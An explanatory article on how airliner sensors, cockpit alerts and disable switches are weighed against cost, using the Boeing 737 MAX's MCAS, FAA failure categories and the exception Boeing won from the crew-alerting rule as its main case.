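# Extra sensors, alerts and disable switches in airliners: how their cost is weighed against safety

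## What can extra sensors, alerts and switches do when automatic flight control fails?

Computers on modern airliners move the control surfaces on their own, using measurements from sensors on the outside of the aircraft, so a false reading can make the aircraft move the wrong way. Manufacturers can guard against this by adding another sensor for comparison, a cockpit alert, or a switch that lets the pilots turn the automatic function off. All of these cost money to design, test and maintain, and some require airlines to retrain their pilots, so manufacturers and regulators have to decide which are worth having. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case, because two of the aircraft crashed within five months and Boeing's internal arguments about cost later became public.

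### Sensors, computers and the tail

The sensor central to the MAX accidents measures angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing gives more lift as this angle grows, up to a limit beyond which it stalls and loses lift. An angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane that turns with the airflow, and the 737 has one on each side of the nose. Pitot probes (short tubes that face forward) measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which the aircraft's computers use to work out airspeed. Radio altimeters measure the aircraft's height by bouncing a radio signal off the ground. This measurement matters most near landing.

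A faulty angle-of-attack vane on a 737 can also make the airspeed and altitude readings on the pilots' screens wrong, as an avionics manager explained in Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), a company article about newer versions of the aircraft. One broken part can therefore look to the pilots like three separate faults.

The readings go to two flight control computers, which can move the tail. Two surfaces there control whether the nose points up or down. The elevators are hinged flaps that the pilots move with the control column. The horizontal stabilizer, the whole tailplane in front of them, pivots slowly through about 17 degrees in all. Adjusting it, which pilots call trimming, sets the balance around which the elevators work. Pilots can trim with thumb switches on the control wheel, which run an electric motor, or by turning a wheel in the cockpit by hand.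 The stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, and if it moves far enough nose-down, pulling back on the column no longer brings the nose up.

The last part is the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall. Each pilot's column has its own shaker, which depends on the vane on that side. A mechanical link joins the columns, so a single bad vane can shake both.

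### How MCAS worked

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software in the 737 MAX's flight control computers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) described it in the review that cleared the MAX to fly again. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous generation, the 737 NG, and had to mount them higher and farther forward. Near a stall or in a hard turn, the new engines made the control column feel lighter in the pilot's hands than US rules allow. Boeing designed MCAS to push the nose down a little at high angles of attack, which makes the column heavier to pull. The FAA concluded that the MAX would not meet the regulations without MCAS or something like it.

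MCAS activated only in manual flight with the flaps up, and only when the angle of attack rose above a threshold that varied with speed. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed, where the tail has less effect, one command could move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees, which took a little over nine seconds. When the angle of attack fell again, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.

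A stuck or badly calibrated vane prevents that last step because its reading does not fall. If the pilots then did nothing, MCAS would command the stabilizer once and stop. But pilots who feel the nose drop will use the thumb switches to bring it up, and in the original design, releasing the switch reset MCAS, which made a new command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount, no matter how far it had already moved.

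Boeing had assumed that pilots who trimmed would trim all the way back to balance. If, purely for illustration, MCAS moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down each time and the pilot reversed only 1.5, the stabilizer would be 5 degrees out of place after five rounds, more than a quarter of its entire travel. Pulling back on the column, a pilot's instinctive response, normally interrupts nose-down movement of the stabilizer on a 737. But MCAS had to operate while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing let it bypass that safeguard, and pilots could not stop it that way.

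On any given flight, MCAS relied on a single vane, because only one of the two flight control computers ran it and that computer used the vane on its own side.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, false data from one angle-of-attack sensor had set off MCAS. On the Ethiopian flight, the nose pitched down four times without any action by the crew, according to *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary.

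### What each fix does

Some vane failures are easy to catch. If a wire breaks, the unit that processes the vane's signal detects the electrical fault and stops marking the reading as valid. But if a bird bends the vane, or a workshop calibrates it wrongly (as happened with the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft), the circuit stays intact and the wrong reading is still marked as valid. The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data, and most of the equipment in dispute is meant to deal with it.

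A second sensor makes such an error visible. If the left vane reads 3 degrees and the right reads 22, at least one is wrong. Two sensors alone can't show which one, so the safe response is usually to stop using both. If the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, Boeing's revised software disables MCAS and the related speed trim function for the rest of the flight. Choosing that limit took some judgment. Two working vanes on opposite sides of the nose never match exactly, because air flows differently past each side in manoeuvres, and too tight a limit would keep switching off a function that was working.

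An airliner can tolerate losing MCAS because it almost never flies in the conditions where MCAS would activate. Switching off a function that the aircraft needs continuously is much worse, so designers want a third sensor. The computer can then use the middle of the three readings, a method engineers call voting. If three vanes read 3, 4 and 22 degrees, the computer uses 4, and the broken vane has no effect.

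The 737 has no third vane, but its revised software uses a similar method. It takes the two vane readings and its own previous result, then discards the highest and the lowest. In the FAA's example, inputs of 1, 2 and 4 give 2. If one vane holds steady at 2 while the other flickers between 0 and 4, the result stays at 2. The method handles a flickering signal well, but it cannot replace a third vane, because the previous result came from the same two vanes and gives no independent information about which is right.

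Another way to find the bad vane is to check each one against its expected behavior. A healthy vane swings briefly to a high value as the nose lifts at takeoff, then settles near zero once the aircraft has picked up speed. After a bird strike, a vane may jump to a very high reading and lose the current to its heater. Boeing explained that the enhanced angle-of-attack system on the new 737-10 uses five software checks of this kind. When a vane fails one, the system blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see an AOA FAIL message that names the left or right side. Boeing's engineers went through several million flight records from the 737 NG and MAX, found every angle-of-attack sensor failure in them, and concluded that the new checks would have caught them all. This is good evidence that the checks catch known kinds of failure, but weaker evidence that they would catch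 new ones. Boeing did not say how often the checks would reject a healthy vane.

An alert only gives pilots information, so its value depends on whether they have the time and a procedure to use it. The AOA DISAGREE alert appears when the two angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, a looser test than the one that now shuts off MCAS. Boeing says on its public page about the system that no action or procedure in flight requires pilots to know the angle of attack, and that the alert merely adds context when the two sides show different airspeeds or altitudes. That is a fair description of the checklists, but a crew facing a shaking control column and conflicting airspeeds has to guess at a cause, and this alert points to one. The alert also prompts an entry in the maintenance log, which matters for the arithmetic below.

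A switch lets pilots act on a failure once they have worked out what it is. The MAX always had two cutout switches on the centre console that stop the stabilizer motor, and with it MCAS. They also disable the thumb switches, so the crew has to turn the trim wheel by hand. Boeing supplied no switch for MCAS alone. The 737-10 adds a switch that silences the stick shaker when it goes off falsely, but does nothing to the controls. It is meant to let the pilots think, and a Boeing engineer described it as a backup for any bad reading that gets past the software checks. The danger is that pilots silence a true warning.

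Designers can also limit the harm the function can do, which needs no new equipment. The revised MCAS commands the stabilizer only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and it can no longer move the stabilizer farther than the pilots can counteract with the column alone. If a false reading gets past every check, the crew can still control the airplane.

A faulty chip in a flight control computer could move the stabilizer even if both angle-of-attack vanes worked perfectly, so the revised software has each computer check the other's stabilizer commands. If the commands differ from the checking computer's own calculation for a total of one second, that computer takes over and blocks them.

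### What a second sensor is worth

The case for redundancy, meaning more than one independent source, rests on multiplying the probabilities of failure. The figures below are invented to show the method and do not come from Boeing or the FAA. In this example, each vane gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 3,000 hours per aircraft each year, or 3 million hours a year in all.

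With one vane in control, there are 30 false activations a year across the fleet. If the software acts only when both vanes read high, a false activation requires both to fail in the same hour. The chance of that is one in 100,000 times one in 100,000, or one in 10 billion, which works out to about one case across the fleet every 3,300 years.

| Arrangement | False activations a year | Shutdowns of the function a year |
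|---|---|---|
| One vane | 30 | 0 |
| Two vanes, either one can trigger | 60 | 0 |
| Two vanes, both must agree | 0.0003 | 60 |
| Three vanes, middle value | 0.0009 | close to 0 |

The effect of a second vane depends on how the system uses the two readings. If either vane can trigger the function, the extra sensor doubles the false activations. If both must agree, false activations almost disappear, but the function shuts down whenever either vane fails, which happens twice as often as a single vane would fail. A third vane mostly helps keep the function running when one fails.

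The multiplication also works only if the first fault is short-lived. If nobody repairs a bad vane for 100 flight hours, a second failure could happen at any point in those hours, and in this example the chance of a double failure rises about two hundredfold. An alert that sends a mechanic to the vane the same evening therefore improves safety even if the pilots do nothing in response during the flight.

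Similar reasoning applies to part of the revised MAX's design. When the system detects an electrical failure in one vane, MCAS keeps operating with the other, so it again depends on a single sensor for the rest of that flight. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then make only one command of at most 2.5 degrees.

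The earlier figure assumes that the two vanes fail independently, but vanes of the same design, on the same aircraft in the same weather, can fail for the same reason. If, in the example, one vane failure in every hundred came from something that affects both vanes, such as ice, double failures would happen once in 10 million hours. That is a thousand times the earlier rate, and it would mean a false activation in the fleet about every three years instead of every 3,300. A third identical vane would hardly help, since the same ice would reach it too.

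Icing is still a problem for angle-of-attack sensors. *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* (Ryan, 2026), an AVweb report, describes an FAA plan to make operators of older 737s fit new heaters to both the left and right sensors, after water froze in the vane pivots of related hardware and set off false stick shakers. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), a similar proposal for the Boeing 727, the FAA warned that bad data from frozen vanes could lead to loss of control. Crew mistakes can also affect several sensors at once. A proposal on the US Department of Transportation (DOT) website would modify the anti-icing system on 737 NGs because crews had failed to turn on probe heat, which protects both the angle-of-attack sensors and the pitot probes. Against shared causes like these, a better heater or a check that uses a different physical measurement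 can help more than another copy of the same vane.

### Who decides

The manufacturer chooses the design and must show that it meets the rules, which classify failures by severity and require the most severe to be the rarest. For an American aircraft, the FAA decides whether the design complies, but it authorises a unit inside Boeing to make some findings on its behalf. When it approved the smallest MAX, the 737-7, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work in novel, complex or safety-critical areas, including flight controls and crew alerting. If a danger is found after an aircraft enters service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct it.

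Other countries make their own decisions about the aircraft on their registers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Transport Canada examine American designs before accepting them, and they can ask for more than the FAA did. The switch that silences the stick shaker exists because Canada demanded it, arguing that the noise and vibration make it harder for pilots to fly.

A law the US Congress passed in 2022 requires every MAX to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, according to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). The deadlines run from the approval of the 737-10, which the FAA granted on 20 October 2026. Newly built aircraft must therefore comply from October 2027 and those already flying by October 2029, according to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026).

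## When do certification rules allow a function to depend on one sensor?

No general US rule stops an automatic function from relying on one sensor. Approval depends on how much harm a false reading could do, and the manufacturer makes the first assessment of that harm. The FAA approved MCAS, which took its angle of attack from a single vane.

The governing rule is 14 CFR 25.1309, part of the US safety standards for large aircraft, and it covers nearly every system on board. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current guidance on meeting it.

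### Categories and limits

Engineers ask what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped working, or acted when it should not. They categorize every bad outcome, or "failure condition", by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. The category determines how rare the failure condition must be. The last column of the table applies each limit to the invented fleet used earlier, which flies 3 million hours a year.

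| Category | Effect | Limit per flight hour | Same limit in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 a year |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, or significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to do its tasks reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | One every 3 years |
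| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | One every 330 years |

The limits apply to each failure condition separately. They are deliberately approximate because nobody knows the exact failure rates of parts, and the FAA may accept a calculated result two or three times the limit.

The rule also prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition. Engineers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. The FAA exempts only failures that any experienced engineer would agree will not happen, and it does not accept a probability calculation as proof of that. Angle-of-attack vanes clearly do not qualify. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) cites a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 140 cases since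 the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged these sensors on US aircraft. The prohibition also covers multiple failures with one cause, so if ice can freeze both vanes at once, the FAA counts that as a single failure.

Whether one vane is enough depends on how severe engineers judge the result of a false reading to be. Suppose, as before, that a vane gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 hours. If the result is a major failure condition, one vane is just good enough. If the result is hazardous, the vane fails a hundred times too often, and the manufacturer needs a much better vane or a second one for comparison. If the result is catastrophic, the rule forbids relying on a single vane, however reliable it is. Two independent, promptly repaired vanes that must agree would both read falsely high only once in 10 billion hours, which satisfies every limit.

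### Where cost enters

These limits contain no cost test, so a manufacturer cannot keep a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic by showing that a second sensor would be too expensive. But the category determines how much redundancy is required, so a lower category permits a cheaper design.

Classifying a failure condition as "major" also permits cheaper analysis. If the system resembles one already flying on other aircraft, the FAA will usually accept an appraisal of the design and a satisfactory service record. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed safety analysis with calculated probabilities. The FAA also expects more rigorous software development for more severe conditions. A manufacturer therefore saves money in several ways by choosing "major" over "hazardous", without anyone having to write down a cost argument.

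If every function needed the protection required where a failure could be catastrophic, airliners would carry many extra sensors and comparison circuits, each of which could fail or shut off something that was working. Matching the protection to the harm a failure could cause directs money to where it does the most good, but only if failures are put in the right categories.

Cost does appear, as the word "practical", in a part of the rule that the FAA added recently. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), also known as Amendment 25-152, took effect on 26 September 2024 and added the definitions of major, hazardous and catastrophic to the regulations, along with the ban on catastrophic single failures. Until then manufacturers had worked from older guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), which called for major conditions to be "improbable" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable".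 European rules had already adopted the finer scale in 2003, and Boeing used the hazardous category for the MAX.

The larger change concerns latent failures, which go unnoticed when they happen. If a latent failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, the manufacturer must now eliminate it as far as is practical or minimize the time it stays hidden. This does not apply if the design would still meet the limits with the hidden failure already present. The rules are stricter where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that adding further protection is impractical, that the chance of the hidden failure being present is no more than 1 in 1,000, and that the other failure occurs no more than about once in 100,000 hours.

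The earlier case of a failed vane left unrepaired for 100 flight hours shows how these terms work together. When the right vane fails, the chance that the left one is already broken is about 1 in 1,000. That chance and each vane's failure rate are both just within their limits. But the double failure would happen about twice in 100 million hours, twenty times the catastrophic limit, so the design does not comply. An alert that got the vane repaired within five flight hours would bring the design inside the catastrophic limit.

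The FAA's guidance on such alerts says that failure monitoring and indication should be reliable, technologically feasible and "economically practicable". A manufacturer can therefore argue against an alert because of its cost, but cannot use cost to justify leaving a catastrophic single failure in place.

The amendment was not a reaction to the MAX. It grew out of expert working groups that the FAA had set up from the 1990s onward, and the EASA had put nearly the same requirements into its own rules in January 2020. The avionics maker Garmin objected that a proposed 1-in-1,000 limit on all serious hidden failures could force redesigns of conventional systems, and the FAA moved that general limit into non-binding guidance. The FAA put the remaining cost at minimal, since American manufacturers already had to satisfy the Europeans. (Whether a new version of an old aircraft has to meet the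 amended text depends on the changed product rule.)

The new provisions apply only where the outcome could be hazardous or catastrophic, so they would not cover a function that relies on a single vane if the manufacturer considers its failures major at worst. For MCAS, then, the failure category largely determined whether the function could depend on one sensor.

### How Boeing rated MCAS

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which airliners spend nearly all their time. Boeing rated it as hazardous in a steep, tightening turn, which airline pilots almost never fly. The House Committee found that Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate MCAS as dangerous enough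 to need redundant features such as a second vane.

Both ratings depended on Boeing's assumptions that a false activation would feel like runaway stabilizer trim and that the crew would complete the procedure for that fault within four seconds. Runaway stabilizer trim is a known fault in which the electric motor drives the stabilizer toward one end of its travel. In four seconds, MCAS could move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees.

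Boeing had evidence against this assumption before the MAX first flew. In November 2012 one of its engineers emailed colleagues about simulator runs in which the stabilizer ran away during a tightening turn. One test pilot, working well with a colleague, dealt with it in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switch and called the result catastrophic, because it was no longer possible to stop the aircraft from overspeeding. The engineer thought not all pilots would recognise the problem quickly enough, and asked whether Boeing should keep the hazardous rating or "step up to catastrophic".

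Boeing kept the hazardous rating. Two pilots in an extreme manoeuvre are weak evidence about reaction times in general, but both were professional test pilots, and one took far longer than the assumed time. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out the single-vane design, because the rules do not allow a catastrophic single failure, however unlikely it is calculated to be. Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and it told the House Committee that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

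The safety calculation doesn't account for crews that sometimes respond too slowly. The FAA considers it infeasible to put numbers on crew errors, so if engineers judge that the crew can cope, the analysis assumes the crew always does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one crew in a hundred fails to stop a false activation. With 30 false activations a year, the example fleet would have a crash about every three years, or one per 10 million flight hours, which is a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures. The real MAX fleet was much smaller than the example fleet and lost two aircraft in its first two years of service.

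In March 2016 Boeing changed MCAS in a way that made the pilots' reaction time matter more. The original design worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The original command finished in just over two seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to react faced the same stabilizer movement as one who took three. The new command ran for more than nine seconds, and each second of delay within that time made the aircraft harder to recover.

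The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel that the FAA convened from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some supporting documents, including the preliminary safety assessment, to describe MCAS's expansion to low speeds. Boeing replied to the House Committee that it had told the FAA and foreign regulators about the expansion many times, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because officials can hear about a change, or see it work correctly in a test, without checking whether the failure category still holds.

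By then, fewer FAA engineers could check. The FAA had at first kept the authority to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's version of one and delegated the approval to the unit inside Boeing that acts on the FAA's behalf. In January 2017 it rejected the other because of errors, but at the same time let that unit approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

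Boeing's engineers discussed false and repeated activations in June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his attempts to trim. One engineer wrote that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabilizer far out of place, but did not consider this a safety problem. Another assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the angle-of-attack data were faulty, but it could not do so for "valid erroneous" data from a bent or miscalibrated vane. Participants in a review meeting on 22 June concluded that a false high reading needed no redesign, because other systems such as the stick shaker would also react and MCAS was small in comparison.

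That reasoning assumes the other warnings made the fault easier to handle, but they competed for the pilots' attention. Boeing also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, although incomplete corrections add up. It recorded the reasoning for that judgment in an email but not in the formal certification documents.

### What the reviews concluded

The NTSB compared what Boeing had assumed pilots would do with what crews did on the two flights that crashed and on a Lion Air flight just before the first crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault but landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none did what Boeing had assumed. Boeing's simulator tests had examined the stabilizer's movement without the stick shaker and the warnings of conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that a bad vane also causes, so they did not test whether pilots could recognize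 a trim problem amid those alerts. The NTSB also faulted the FAA for letting manufacturers make such assumptions without clear guidance on how several simultaneous alerts affect a crew, and it issued seven recommendations.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies behind the FAA's figures for how fast pilots recognise a fault and react to it, and noted that in real accidents pilots often take much longer. It also found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in pieces, through groups that did not talk to each other. The panel believed that if the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, the formal document in which the FAA and a manufacturer work through a novel feature. The FAA wrote 88 issue papers for the MAX, none of them about MCAS. The panel thought that one on MCAS would probably have revealed that the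 stabilizer could overpower the elevators. This is a judgment about what people would have done, but the problem was not obscure, since Boeing's own engineers had written about a "large mistrim" in 2016.

A special committee of the Transportation Department reported in January 2020 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but acknowledged that nobody had been required to assess the safety of the aircraft as a whole and that communication had sometimes been fragmented. The FAA had reached a similar conclusion in a draft review in February 2019, between the two crashes. According to the House Committee, the draft listed gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances", and the FAA never finished it.

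The House Committee called the fact that a compliant aircraft crashed twice in less than five months "clear evidence" of a fundamentally flawed regulatory system. Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language about Boeing is harsh throughout, but its most damaging material comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

The special committee and the House Committee disagree less about the facts than about what "compliant" means. The rule forbids a single failure from being catastrophic. On two flights one faulty vane led to the loss of the aircraft, so the design did not in substance meet the rule. The demonstration of compliance did meet it, because it counted the pilots' quick reaction as a second line of defence without testing that reaction under realistic conditions. The special committee was right that people followed the steps, but that is weak reassurance when the steps allowed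 an untested assumption to determine the hazard category. The House Committee has the stronger argument, though its evidence counts against the way manufacturers assign categories more than against the categories themselves or their numerical limits.

### How the guidance on pilots has changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Section 115 required the FAA to make manufacturers document certain technical details, failure modes and the pilot response times they assume. The FAA carried this out mainly through *System Design and Analysis*, which replaced the 1988 guidance in August 2024.

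A manufacturer whose safety case depends on the crew should now verify that the aircraft gives the indications the crew needs, that the crew will recognise them, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The FAA expects the manufacturer to consult pilots and human-factors specialists and, in complex situations, to confirm the result in a simulator or in flight. The manufacturer must also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and how several failures at once might affect the crew's performance. For a hazardous condition, it should show that the aircraft and crew still have enough capability to keep the condition from becoming catastrophic. The guidance adds that crew action should not replace proper system design.

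Applying these questions to MCAS would have drawn attention to the test pilot who responded slowly in 2012 and to the warnings missing from Boeing's simulator runs. But it would not have settled the answer. The guidance gives no new figure in seconds to replace the old ones, and it is only one acceptable way of meeting the rule, so a manufacturer may choose another. It also still treats the pilots' response as all or nothing. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew responds as required.

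## How can cost excuse a new version of an old aircraft from a newer rule?

The limits on failures contain no cost test, but the rule that decides which standards an aircraft must meet does. An all-new airliner must meet the standards in force when its manufacturer applies for approval. A manufacturer that changes an airliner the FAA has already approved can ask to meet an older standard instead, on the grounds that the newer one would cost too much for the safety it adds. Boeing made that request for the 737 MAX, and in April 2014 the FAA excused the aircraft from parts of its rule on cockpit warnings.

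### Which standards apply to a changed aircraft

Each approved design has a type certificate, which records the standards it met. The 737's dates from 1967, and Boeing amended it to cover later versions, known as derivatives, such as the MAX. A manufacturer needs a new certificate only if it changes the design, power, thrust or weight so much that the FAA would have to check almost the whole aircraft again.

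The changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, covers changes short of that. By default, the change and every part of the aircraft it affects must meet the standards in force on the date of application. That date can move if the project runs late. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), written by a committee of manufacturers and trade associations that advises the agency on rewriting the rule, gives an example. A company applies in February 2023 to fit an existing airliner with larger, heavier engines and expects approval by December 2027. If approval slips to December 2029, the application date moves to February 2025, and the September 2024 amendment on system safety applies.

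The rule's four exceptions each let the manufacturer use an older version of a standard, but never one older than the version already on the aircraft's certificate. An exemption is a separate procedure.

| Way out of a newer standard | When the FAA can allow it | Public comment before approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Exception: change not significant | The aircraft keeps its general configuration and principles of construction, and the assumptions behind its approval still hold | No |
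| Exception: area not affected | The change does not affect that part of the aircraft | No |
| Exception: no material contribution to safety | The newer standard would add little safety on this particular aircraft | No |
| Exception: impractical | The newer standard would add some safety, but too little for what it costs | Not when the FAA approved the MAX; Congress has since told the FAA to require it |
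| Exemption | The FAA finds that releasing the applicant from the standard would not harm safety, or that the design is at least as safe without it | Yes, under the FAA's own procedures |

In the committee's example, the new engine controls would meet the 2024 amendment on system safety. For small adaptations of existing systems, the company would ask to keep the older version of the rule, arguing that meeting the newer one would not contribute materially to safety.

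The "not significant" exception covered the redesign of MCAS after the crashes. The FAA judged that the new software did not change the aircraft's general configuration or the assumptions behind its approval, so Boeing had to meet the standards already set for the MAX, not those in force in 2020. Boeing therefore kept the relief it had won on cockpit warnings.

The committee argues that applying current standards too widely can reduce safety. If a modest improvement to an old aircraft had to meet every current standard for the parts it affected, the manufacturer might drop the improvement, and airlines would keep flying the aircraft without it. This is a good reason to have exceptions, but a cost test also favors the oldest designs. The further an aircraft's systems are from current practice, the more it costs to update them, and the easier it is for the manufacturer to show that the cost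 is too high. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended criteria for recognizing when the core of an old design cannot support the safety advances in newer rules. In those cases, the manufacturer would have to change the design or apply for a new certificate.

### What counts as impractical

The FAA explains "impractical" in advisory circular 21.101-1B, a guidance document last reissued in March 2016. Under the FAA's test, as quoted by the Seattle Times, the design must already come close to meeting the newer standard, and the manufacturer must show that full compliance would require substantially more spending for "a very small increase in the level of safety".

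The guidance's test puts no number on "substantial" or "very small", unlike the limits on failures. Suppose, for illustration, that better cockpit alerts would prevent one crash over the life of a fleet. If they cost $10 billion, most people would accept that they were impractical. If they cost $300 million and the crash would have killed 150 people, they would cost $2 million per life saved, and refusing to pay that would be hard to defend. The answer depends on the estimated cost and the number of crashes prevented, and Boeing supplied the evidence on both in the MAX's case.

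Nobody outside the process could check that evidence. For an exemption, the FAA publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and invites comment. It settles an exception in an issue paper called the G-1, which records the standards an aircraft must meet, and it does not invite comment on that paper. According to the committee, the general law on federal rulemaking does not require public comment on either kind of decision, because each concerns one particular design, but the FAA has chosen to invite it for exemptions.

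The FAA publishes the resulting list of standards in a document called the type certificate data sheet. An expert could have seen there that the MAX did not meet all of the alerting rule, but the list does not give a manufacturer's reasons. Boeing's cost argument became public only after both crashes.

### The clauses that Boeing did not have to meet

The FAA adopted the current version of its crew-alerting rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, in 2010. Alerts must show the crew what is wrong and what to do about it, and pilots must be able to understand them even when several appear at once. The rule ranks alerts by urgency as warnings, cautions and advisories, and requires designers to limit the effects of false alerts.

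On the 737, a fault that needs attention turns on a "master caution" light below the windscreen. A panel of six lights beside it shows the pilots which part of the cockpit has the specific warning light. Boeing's other modern airliners have a newer system, the Engine-Indicating and Crew-Alerting System (EICAS), which shows written messages on a central screen, colored by urgency. According to The Seattle Times, the current rule closely matches what EICAS can do.

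The FAA excused the MAX from four clauses of the rule. One of them requires a way to suppress a false alert that interferes with the crew's ability to fly. The stick shaker was such an alert on both accident flights. It ran throughout, and the pilots had no way to stop it.

Two of the others probably concern clauses of the alerting rule, because the standards that the FAA applied to the revised MCAS software include "additional design requirements and conditions" for two of its clauses. Such conditions normally accompany an exception, and they require an aircraft to be safer than the old standard demands without fully meeting the new one. One clause defines a caution as an alert that needs the crew's immediate awareness but not an immediate response. The other requires that pilots be able to acknowledge and silence the lights and sounds that draw attention to an alert.

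The rest of the rule still applied in principle. The FAA's list of standards for the revised software includes the clauses on telling pilots what is wrong and what to do, and on removing an alert when its cause has gone. It omits the clause that alerts must be intelligible when several appear together, as they did on both accident flights. The list covers only the standards the FAA considered relevant to the software change, so the omission does not prove that the MAX was excused from that clause.

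Critics have argued that even the remaining clauses were not fully applied. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a paper on the US Senate Commerce Committee's website, contends that the MAX as first delivered broke the basic requirement to give pilots the information to identify a fault. It adds that the FAA later accepted better procedures and training in place of a design that met the current rule. The FAA responds that it assessed the alerts, procedures and training together, as one system. That is a reasonable way to judge whether the MAX was safe to fly again, but it relies on pilots remembering their training when several alerts go off, and the newer rule was meant to reduce that reliance.

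### Boeing's case that the benefit was small

Boeing first cited the 737's service record. By 2011 all versions had flown 321 million hours and made 213 million departures, including 80 million hours and 42 million departures by the 737 NG. Boeing found that the alerting system had played a part in three fatal 737 accidents between 2002 and 2011. They involved Helios Airways in 2005, Aeroflot-Nord in 2008 and Turkish Airlines in 2009, and killed 218 people in all. After each one Boeing had designed a new light or voice alert for the specific problem. It concluded that it had no reason to expect the MAX's accident rate to differ significantly from the NG's.

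Boeing's argument has some force. If poor alerting contributed to three fatal accidents in ten years, a perfect alerting system could have prevented three at most. Boeing had since dealt with the specific cause of each, so the number left to prevent was presumably smaller. An FAA safety engineer, speaking anonymously to The Seattle Times, accepted that safety should not depend on fixes made after fatal accidents but still thought Boeing's position "not a totally invalid argument".

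But the test is how much safer the new version would be with better alerts, and the 737's record with the old ones doesn't show that. The estimate of at most three accidents holds only if future failures resemble past ones. Each of Boeing's fixes addressed a confusion that had already killed people, and none could help with a fault that had not yet occurred. The rule instead sets general requirements for how alerts behave, whatever the fault.

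The MAX also had MCAS, which the 737 NG did not, so the NG's record could not show how crews would handle false alerts while software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA's decision rested on the assumption that the new version would fail in the same ways as the old one. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument almost two years before Boeing expanded MCAS, and the process did not require anyone to revisit that assumption when the design changed.

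In March 2022 the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does federally funded research, completed a study of the exception for the FAA. The study was internal until a newspaper posted it online. According to AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* (2022), MITRE called the decision "inherently flawed" and said that Boeing had patched the 737's alerts after each crash when it could have installed the better systems already in its other aircraft.

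### The $10 billion estimate

Boeing estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion in 2013 dollars. This covered a "significant design change" to the aircraft and revising all the training and documents for the existing alerts, which 75,000 pilots and many mechanics and engineers used. Airlines would have paid much of the training cost. The FAA agreed that the safety benefit was "not commensurate with the costs necessary to comply".

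Counting the airlines' costs was legitimate, because a safety rule imposes them regardless of who pays. The $10 billion total is harder to accept. If it had all been spent on pilots, it would have come to about $133,000 for each of the 75,000. If retraining cost $20,000 a pilot, a hypothetical but fairly generous figure, the total would be $1.5 billion, leaving more than $8 billion for redesigning the alerting system and rewriting the documents. MITRE's analysts pointed out that $10 billion could pay for the development of an entire new airplane.

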